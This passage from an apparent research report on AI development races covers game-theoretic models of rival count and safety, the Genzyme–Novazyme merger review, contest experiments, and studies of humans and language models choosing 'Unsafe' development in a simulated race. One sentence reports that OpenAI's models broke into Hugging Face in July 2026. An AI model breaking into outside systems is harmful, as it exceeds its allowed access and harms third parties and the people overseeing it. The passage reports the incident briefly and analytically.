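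The paper also finds that a cautious public entrant can sometimes lower the risk. The Harris School describes a government project that puts safety before speed and encourages private firms to be more careful. More rivals can therefore mean less risk if the newcomer is different enough from the others.

### Why the models disagree

The table compares what happens in several models as the number of rivals grows.

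| Model | Effect of more rivals | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Loury | The discovery comes sooner, and free entry brings in too many firms | The prize |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Risk usually rises, but can fall if capability matters much more than skipping precautions | The prize and the range of teams' capabilities |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Risk rises | The industry's total resources |
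| Gan | Risk rises in the main examples, even where each lab slows down | Resources per lab, and hazard either per lab or in total |
| Polborn | Risk rises from one player to two, then falls | Each player's loss in a disaster, and the most eager player's prize |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A second firm can delay the point at which development stops | Each firm's speed |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the danger a firm considers when it speeds up slightly. In a Tullock contest where firms trade care for speed, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a firm's recklessness is dangerous only if it wins. More rivals reduce the benefit of speeding up, but they reduce each firm's chance of winning by more, so each firm becomes more reckless.

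In Polborn's model, by contrast, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's adds to the danger whether or not it wins. As the number of rivals grows, the player gains less from loosening its restrictions, but most of the expected loss remains, because it would lose just as much in a catastrophe however many rivals it had. More rivals therefore make each player more careful, provided the prize is worth no more than the player would lose in a catastrophe.

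Polborn's result also depends on who joins the race. In the earlier example with two players and a decisiveness of 3, the risk is 7 per cent, and a third player like them would lower it to 6 per cent. But if the third player valued winning at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the risk would rise to 15 per cent, because the most eager player determines how tight the restrictions can be. A larger field is more likely to include someone unusually eager. It is also more likely to include someone who underestimates the danger, a possibility Polborn's model leaves out because its players all agree about the danger.

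Gan's results depend heavily on how the model divides the hazard. If new labs leave the industry's total hazard at a given pace unchanged, each lab is responsible for a smaller share and has less reason to slow down. Two labs then devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability, three devote 50 per cent and four devote 95 per cent, and the risk rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs, and labs can slow down when a fourth joins. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because there are more sources of danger.

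These assumptions fit different events. A merger that keeps both firms' staff and chips leaves the industry's total resources unchanged, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A newcomer with money from outside the industry adds resources, as in Gan's model. A regulator therefore can't use the same estimate of how the number of rivals affects risk to decide whether to block a merger and whether to discourage a new entrant.

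More rivals also make it harder to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping, when the risk is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If each rival would independently stop with probability 90 per cent, the chance that all of them stop is 90 per cent with one rival but only 66 per cent with four. In Gan's model, when n labs are level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times each lab's ordinary business, which is three times for three labs and 15 times for five. Below that threshold, they speed up.

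### The case for more rivals

A lone developer may be careful about accidents and still be dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, reports warnings that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control. The race models omit this risk because any AI that works counts as a success in them.

Including the risk that the winner abuses its AGI could reverse the ranking. In the example with a fixed pool of resources, the risk of disaster is 14 per cent with one firm and 25 per cent with three. Suppose the winner of a three-firm race would never abuse its AGI. Three firms would then be safer than one if a lone firm that succeeded had more than a 12 per cent chance of using its AGI to do as much harm as a disaster. But having rivals during the race may not restrain the winner afterwards. If a short lead proves decisive,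 the winner could have as much power as a firm that never had a rival.

A lone firm may also become complacent. Its customers can't leave for a safer supplier, its staff can't easily take their skills elsewhere, and outsiders have no similar company to compare it with. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on job candidates having other companies to turn down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should make developers invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because reliability is part of a product's quality. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks and argues that leading companies neglect the research needed to investigate them.

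One reason for that difference is that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Adding rivals is therefore more likely to improve the safety that buyers can see than the safety that matters most in these models.

Having several developers can also protect against a mistaken approach to safety. Suppose three labs each try a different method of keeping AI under control, and each method independently has a 70 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. This is a strong argument for variety if the labs can test their methods before any system becomes dangerous and then share the one that works. But if all three deploy their systems without knowing which methods work, and one failure is enough to ruin everyone, the chance of disaster is 66 per cent,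 compared with 30 per cent for a lone lab with one method.

Variety therefore helps most during research and can do harm at deployment. One developer could try several methods, though its managers might be reluctant to fund a team that expected the main project to fail. Several developers could also copy the same method, as Dasgupta and Maskin's work on research portfolios suggests, and then having more labs would provide little protection if that method failed.

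### What competition does to innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition produces more innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms with market power were best placed to do ambitious research, because they could worry less about rivals' short-term responses. Arrow's example points the other way, because in it a cost-saving invention is worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor who can license it to competing producers.

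Richard Gilbert's 2006 survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, concluded that economic theory doesn't predict the same effect of competition on innovation in every market. The effect depends on such things as whether the innovator gets exclusive rights and whether the invention is a new product or a cheaper way of making an old one. Gilbert thought many statistical studies had been inconclusive because they ignored these differences.

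In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British companies' profit margins with their patents from 1973 to 1994 and found an inverted U, with innovation greatest at a middling level of competition. When firms are equally advanced, more competition cuts their profits and gives each a reason to get ahead by innovating. When one firm is behind, more competition lowers what it would earn by catching up, so it puts less effort into innovating. In their model, industries with weak competition tend to have equally advanced firms, and those with strong competition tend to have a leader and a follower. More competition therefore raises innovation at first and lowers it later.

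Later work has made the inverted U look less general. Correa (2012) reanalysed the same British data, allowing for a change in the American patent courts in the early 1980s, and found that innovation rose with competition before the change but had no clear relationship with competition afterwards. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Given these findings, regulators have little reason to expect that adding or removing one competitor will have a predictable effect on innovation.

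Patent counts are even less informative about precaution, because a discovery adds to the count whatever harm it might do. If competition increases innovation, it may speed up research on safety as well as research on dangerous capabilities, and the total number of patents does not show which gains more.

### Genzyme and Novazyme

In the autumn of 2001, the biotechnology company Genzyme bought Novazyme for about $120 million. They were the only two companies working on a treatment for Pompe disease, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2004). The disease is an inherited muscle disorder that is often fatal and affects fewer than 10,000 people worldwide. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation soon after the purchase and had to decide whether two rivals in research are better than one.

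The prize was unusually well defined. The FTC explained that American law gave the first approved Pompe treatment seven years without competition unless a later treatment proved superior. Competition Policy International (2008) called this a pure innovation case because the two firms would probably not have competed on price during those years. The FTC had to consider whether the merger would delay a treatment or prevent a better one.

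On 13 January 2004, the Commission voted three to one to close the investigation, with one commissioner not taking part. Wald and Feinstein (2004), in *Merger Enforcement in Innovation Markets*, report that for a decade the Commission had challenged drug mergers over lost competition in research. Those challenges had all ended in settlements that explained little of the economic reasoning, so the commissioners' statements in this case attracted wide interest.

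Commissioner Mozelle Thompson dissented. Mondaq's *FTC Closes Three Year Investigation of Consummated Merger in an Innovation Market* reports that he argued the merger had created a monopoly in research on the treatment. He thought the Commission should therefore presume the merger was harmful, and that nobody had rebutted that presumption. He also argued that the merger removed the incentive to compete to develop a better treatment.

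A simple example supports his concern. Suppose the first treatment earns $100 million, and a better one would replace it and earn $110 million. Developing the better treatment costs $30 million and has an even chance of success. An independent rival would expect to earn $55 million, so it would try to develop it. A company that already owned the first treatment would gain only $10 million from success, or $5 million on average, so it would not try. The merger would save $30 million in research costs, but patients would lose the chance of a better drug.

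Timothy Muris, the chairman, thought the effects were too uncertain to presume harm. The investigation drew on hundreds of documents and numerous interviews, according to *Statement of Chairman Timothy J. Muris* (Muris, 2004). Mondaq reports that he said firms, including Genzyme, had already failed to develop treatments of this kind, and that even drugs in the last stage of clinical trials can fail. If each firm had knowledge the other lacked, combining their work might have produced a treatment sooner.

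Muris also rejected the idea that the two companies had been racing. NERA, an economic consultancy that defended the decision, argued that without a race the merger could not change the pace or order in which treatments arrived. It added that less concentration does not necessarily increase research spending, and that more spending does not necessarily speed up innovation. These arguments address the worry about delay better than the worry about quality, because Novazyme might have been working on a better treatment even if it was not trying to finish first.

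Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour, who joined when the case was nearly over, did not vote. In *Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, she quoted the economist Daniel Rubinfeld's view that having fewer and less diverse innovators is likely to mean less innovation, higher prices or worse products. Some lawyers concluded from the outcome that the usual merger rules no longer applied to research. But in its closing letter, the FTC (2004) warned against reading the decision as a finding that the merger was lawful.

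Regulators approved Genzyme's treatment, Myozyme, in April 2006, and Genzyme (2006) announced it as the first treatment approved for the disease. The merger therefore did not stop the first drug, but we can't tell whether two separate companies would have been faster. Genzyme, by then part of the drug company Sanofi, did not win American approval for a redesigned enzyme until 2021. That gap fits Thompson's concern about a superior treatment, though the science may simply have been difficult.

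Both sides in this case treated delay as a harm, because patients were dying without a treatment. In a race for a technology that could ruin everyone, a merger might be welcome because it slowed research, which was Thompson's reason for opposing this one. Muris's objection still applies. Sayyed (2024), in *Non-Price Effects in Mergers*, argues that regulators should look for evidence that firms are racing instead of assuming it from the number of firms in the market. Someone who wants fewer AI developers for safety needs the same kind of evidence.

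### What would settle it

Researchers could measure how long AI developers test their models before and after a competitor enters, leaves or merges with another. They should analyse mergers separately from closures, because a merger can leave the industry's total resources unchanged. If fragmentation causes carelessness, the remaining developers should test for longer after a merger that doesn't change who is ahead. If Polborn is right, going from three similar developers to two should make the remaining two less careful.

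A record of serious incidents would help researchers choose between the models. If nearly all the danger comes from whichever lab is ahead, the models in which only the winner matters are the better guide. If labs further back cause as many serious incidents as the leader, each new lab adds a source of danger, and the care taken by the least careful lab matters most.

Researchers could use a fall in chip prices to test the prediction about critical market size, because cheaper chips give every developer more resources at once. If the prediction holds, developers will respond by putting a larger share of their resources into safety when the market is below the critical size, and a smaller share when it is above. Researchers would need to separate this effect from the effects of new laws and new evidence of danger over the same period.

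The drug industry offers many more cases than AI. Researchers could check whether regulators withdraw drugs, or add safety warnings to them, more often when more firms were developing similar treatments. They could also follow up past merger decisions. Pink Sheet's *FTC vertical merger assessment policy* (2007) quoted William Kovacic, then an FTC commissioner, as wanting to check such decisions against what later happened, especially in high-technology industries. For Pompe disease, that would mean using the two companies' internal plans from 2001 to estimate when each expected to have a treatment, and whether Novazyme's was likely to be better.

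## Whether real competitors behave as the models predict

In the race models, each rival works out its best reply to the others and acts on it. Researchers have tested this assumption with volunteers competing for small sums and with scientists racing to publish. Evidence about AI developers is thinner and shows more about the pressure they feel than about any harm that results.

### Spending in laboratory contests

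Most contest experiments use Tullock's raffle. In the first, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, pairs of players competed for $8. Each would have spent $2 in equilibrium, but they spent significantly more on average. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them, ranging from 10 to 256 per cent, with a median of 72 per cent.

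At that rate, two rivals for a $100 prize would spend $43 each instead of $25. Three or more would together spend more than the prize is worth. In several experiments the players did lose money on average, although any of them could have avoided a loss by spending nothing.

Some of the overspending comes from mistakes. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 tokens, where each player would spend 22.5 in equilibrium. Players who could spend up to 60 tokens spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Neither limit should have mattered, since both were well above the equilibrium. But random choices would average 30 under the first limit and 20 under the second, close to the actual averages.

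Mistakes may also explain why overspending gets worse with more rivals. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta describes, players overspent by 30 per cent in pairs, 61 per cent in groups of four and 230 per cent in groups of nine. Nine rivals who overspent that much on a $100 prize would spend about $293 in total. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports the same pattern across the 30 studies.

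People also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent of players still paid to compete for it, and those who spent more in that contest tended to spend more on real prizes. If a player values winning itself at w, the effective prize is V + w. Two rivals for $100 would each spend 72 per cent more than the model predicts if they valued winning at another $72. Other experiments suggest that many players care about finishing ahead of others, even at some cost to themselves.

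The small stakes make it hard to apply these results to firms. Suppose four people compete for $100 and three of them spend the equilibrium amount, $18.75. If the fourth spends twice that, its expected profit falls from $6.25 to $2.50, a loss too small for most players to learn much from. A firm that doubled a billion-dollar research budget would notice the loss. The pleasure of winning might also be worth a few dollars to a student but be trivial beside a large commercial prize, although nobody knows how it grows with the stakes. Players also spend less when they have to earn their money first, so experiments that give them money probably overstate spending.

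Models in which rivals choose once, without communicating, make restraint look harder than it is. Sheremeta reports that two contestants who can talk to each other usually agree to spend almost nothing. Players also often accept a coin flip in place of a contest, even when the result isn't binding. These findings fit Fudenberg and Koh's hopes for cooperation better than they fit the one-shot models.

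### Who works hardest in a patent race

Experiments on races with several stages can test whether effort depends on who is ahead. Harris and Vickers predicted that when luck affects progress, the leader works harder than the follower. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, as predicted, but this may only have reflected a general tendency to invest more as they progressed.

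*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports results closer to the theory, from a race without luck. In each round, two players chose to advance by zero, one or two steps, and two steps cost more than three times as much as one. If both invested, each gained a free step from the other's research. In equilibrium, level players both take two steps. A player two or more steps behind quits, as in the patent races described earlier, and the leader then takes one step at a time.

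Players worked hardest when they were level, and leaders worked harder than followers. They came closer to equilibrium play in the second half of each session. But they wasted effort in races with unequal starts, where the theory predicts no waste, so some followers must have kept going or some leaders must have gone faster than they needed to. Removing luck may have made the game easier to understand, which would help explain why these players followed the theory better than Zizzo's did.

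Kassab and Xie also summarise two other experiments. Silipo (2005) let players cooperate on research and found that those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but stopped as they approached the finish, which is when Tan expects restraint to fail. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition made level players invest more and laggards invest less, which is the mechanism behind their inverted U.

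### An AI race with human players

None of these players could choose to be careless. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Players were paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

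Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if the winner had chosen it in every round.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 tokens each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61 tokens if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. But a player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, so each side had a reason to be slightly less careful than the other, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

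Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent made players somewhat more careful, but raising it from 60 to 90 did not, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data. A player's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

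The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and the correlation does not prove that the rival's move caused the player's next one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This difference was statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated probability of choosing it again was slightly higher for the leader. The experiment therefore gives only tentative support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard will accept more danger than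 a leader.

The experiment also can't show that rivalry causes carelessness, because every player had a rival. People playing alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often for the higher immediate pay. And a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that matters most in models of AI races.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models into the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The seven models in this comparison ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22 and 33 per cent of the time respectively.

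These figures are hard to interpret, because a model can give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. They also replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q. Changing the story around the game then altered the model's choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q did.

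The models' response to falling behind was just as unstable. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50 per cent) than when it was leading (63 per cent).

None of this is evidence about how AI companies behave, because a model in this game has only a prompt, without a company's shareholders, staff or reputation. Some models may also avoid an option because it is named Unsafe. The study is more useful as a warning about simulations, since a researcher could have found support for almost any theory of racing by choosing the right model and wording. The results may also matter if companies delegate real decisions to AI agents, because agents from different developers could respond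 to the same incentives in opposite ways.

### Biologists in a hurry

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides the best evidence from a real race, again using structural biologists' deposits in the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on measures such as how much detail the data show and how well the model fits them, so researchers can measure the quality of the work separately from its importance. This is rarely possible in other fields.

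Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract. They based the estimate on facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then checked whether teams raced more often over high-potential proteins. They counted a race when a second team had already deposited its own version of the structure by the time the first team's became public.

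In the main sample of 20,434 structures, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, although only about one in ten of the high-potential proteins was. Teams finished the high-potential proteins two and a half months sooner, on work that otherwise took about 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the result. The resulting structures were also 0.7 standard deviations worse, roughly the gap between the median and the 25th percentile.

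Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein tested this and other explanations in several ways:

- They controlled for the size of the protein, a strong predictor of quality, and the estimated gap shrank by only about a tenth.
- They compared structures from the same laboratory, in case careless scientists choose fashionable proteins. The gap in quality remained, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.
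- They looked at human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses but are no more complex than others. Teams finished these about two months sooner, and the structures were 0.2 standard deviations worse.
- They used publicly funded structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These groups try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to fear coming second.

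The last comparison is the most persuasive. On low-potential proteins, the two kinds of scientist did equally good work. As potential rose, quality fell much faster among those competing to publish. Hill and Stein treat the difference of 0.4 standard deviations as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, because the publicly funded groups may care a little about priority too.

They also ran a survey experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and telling some of them that a rival was probably working on it too. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, but the difference was only about 3 per cent on an index of six checks. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Only a small share of those contacted replied, and people may not do what they say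 they would.

The harm was mostly repairable. About 35 per cent of the competing scientists' structures lacked the detail needed for designing drugs. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

This is strong support for the claim that fear of coming second makes researchers less careful, even in a field where Hill and Stein found in *Scooped!* that the winner does not take everything. But it is evidence about quality rather than safety. A poor structure harms nobody directly and another team can redo it, whereas an AI release that ends in catastrophe can't be undone. That may make AI developers more careful than biologists, or it may just make the same haste more harmful.

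### What AI developers have written and done

Some developers' safety policies allow for changes in response to what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 said that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

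That reasoning matches Polborn's model, in which the least careful player determines the level of danger. It is less convincing if each developer's system is a separate source of danger, as in some of Gan's examples. One can also read the clauses as conditional promises. A developer that keeps its safeguards for as long as its rivals keep theirs acts like Fudenberg and Koh's firms when they pace themselves. Rivals who believe it would drop its safeguards if they dropped theirs have a reason to stay careful.

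A clause shows that a company expects pressure, but not that it has yielded to it. Changes in testing time are more direct evidence of how companies behave. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months previously, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the work. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows whether the shorter tests missed anything dangerous.

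OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident caused real harm, but it does not show that rivalry was to blame, because a developer with no competitors would also need to test its models' hacking skills.

Anthropic's six-week delay counts against Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's prediction that teams who know they are exactly level will give up safety altogether. Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's at the time, and it had no agreement that its rivals would wait too. A single delay does not refute the weaker claim that closer races reduce care, since Anthropic might have waited longer with a bigger lead.

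### Which predictions have support

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rivals spend more than is best for them as a group | Strong in the laboratory, where they usually spend even more than the models predict |
| Rivals work hardest when they are level | Good in Kassab and Xie's race; Zizzo found that leaders did not outspend close followers |
| Fear of coming second reduces care | Strong for the quality of protein structures; suggestive for AI developers |
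| Rivals who are behind take more risks | Weak, and from an analysis nobody planned in advance |
| Greater danger makes rivals more careful | Mixed: players responded to a rise from 10 to 60 per cent, but not from 60 to 90 |
| More rivals mean less care | Untested; more rivals do increase overspending in raffles |
| Rivals who share a disaster will stop if the others stop | Untested in these experiments, where a setback hurt only the player who suffered it |

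### What would settle it

The AI race experiment needs a group that plays without a rival. If people choose Unsafe less often when they race only against a fixed target, with the same pay and risk, then rivalry is making them careless. Researchers could also randomly give one player in each pair a head start, as Kassab and Xie did by varying where players began. That would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the choices that put a player there.

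A test of whether the risk of a shared disaster leads rivals to stop would need to let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings and let each player see when the other had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that players would then stop at much higher rates than if they learned of a stop late. Experiments with larger prizes and professional research managers as players would show whether the results hold outside a 20-minute online game.

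The competitor clauses offer a natural test of whether AI developers behave as the models predict. A company that invoked one publicly, as OpenAI promised to do if it used its clause, would reveal which safeguard it dropped and which rival's conduct prompted the change. Outside evaluators could then compare serious incidents involving that company's models before and after the change. A rise in incidents would be evidence of harm as well as competitive pressure. If companies weakened their safeguards without invoking the clauses, their written policies would be a poor guide to their behavior.
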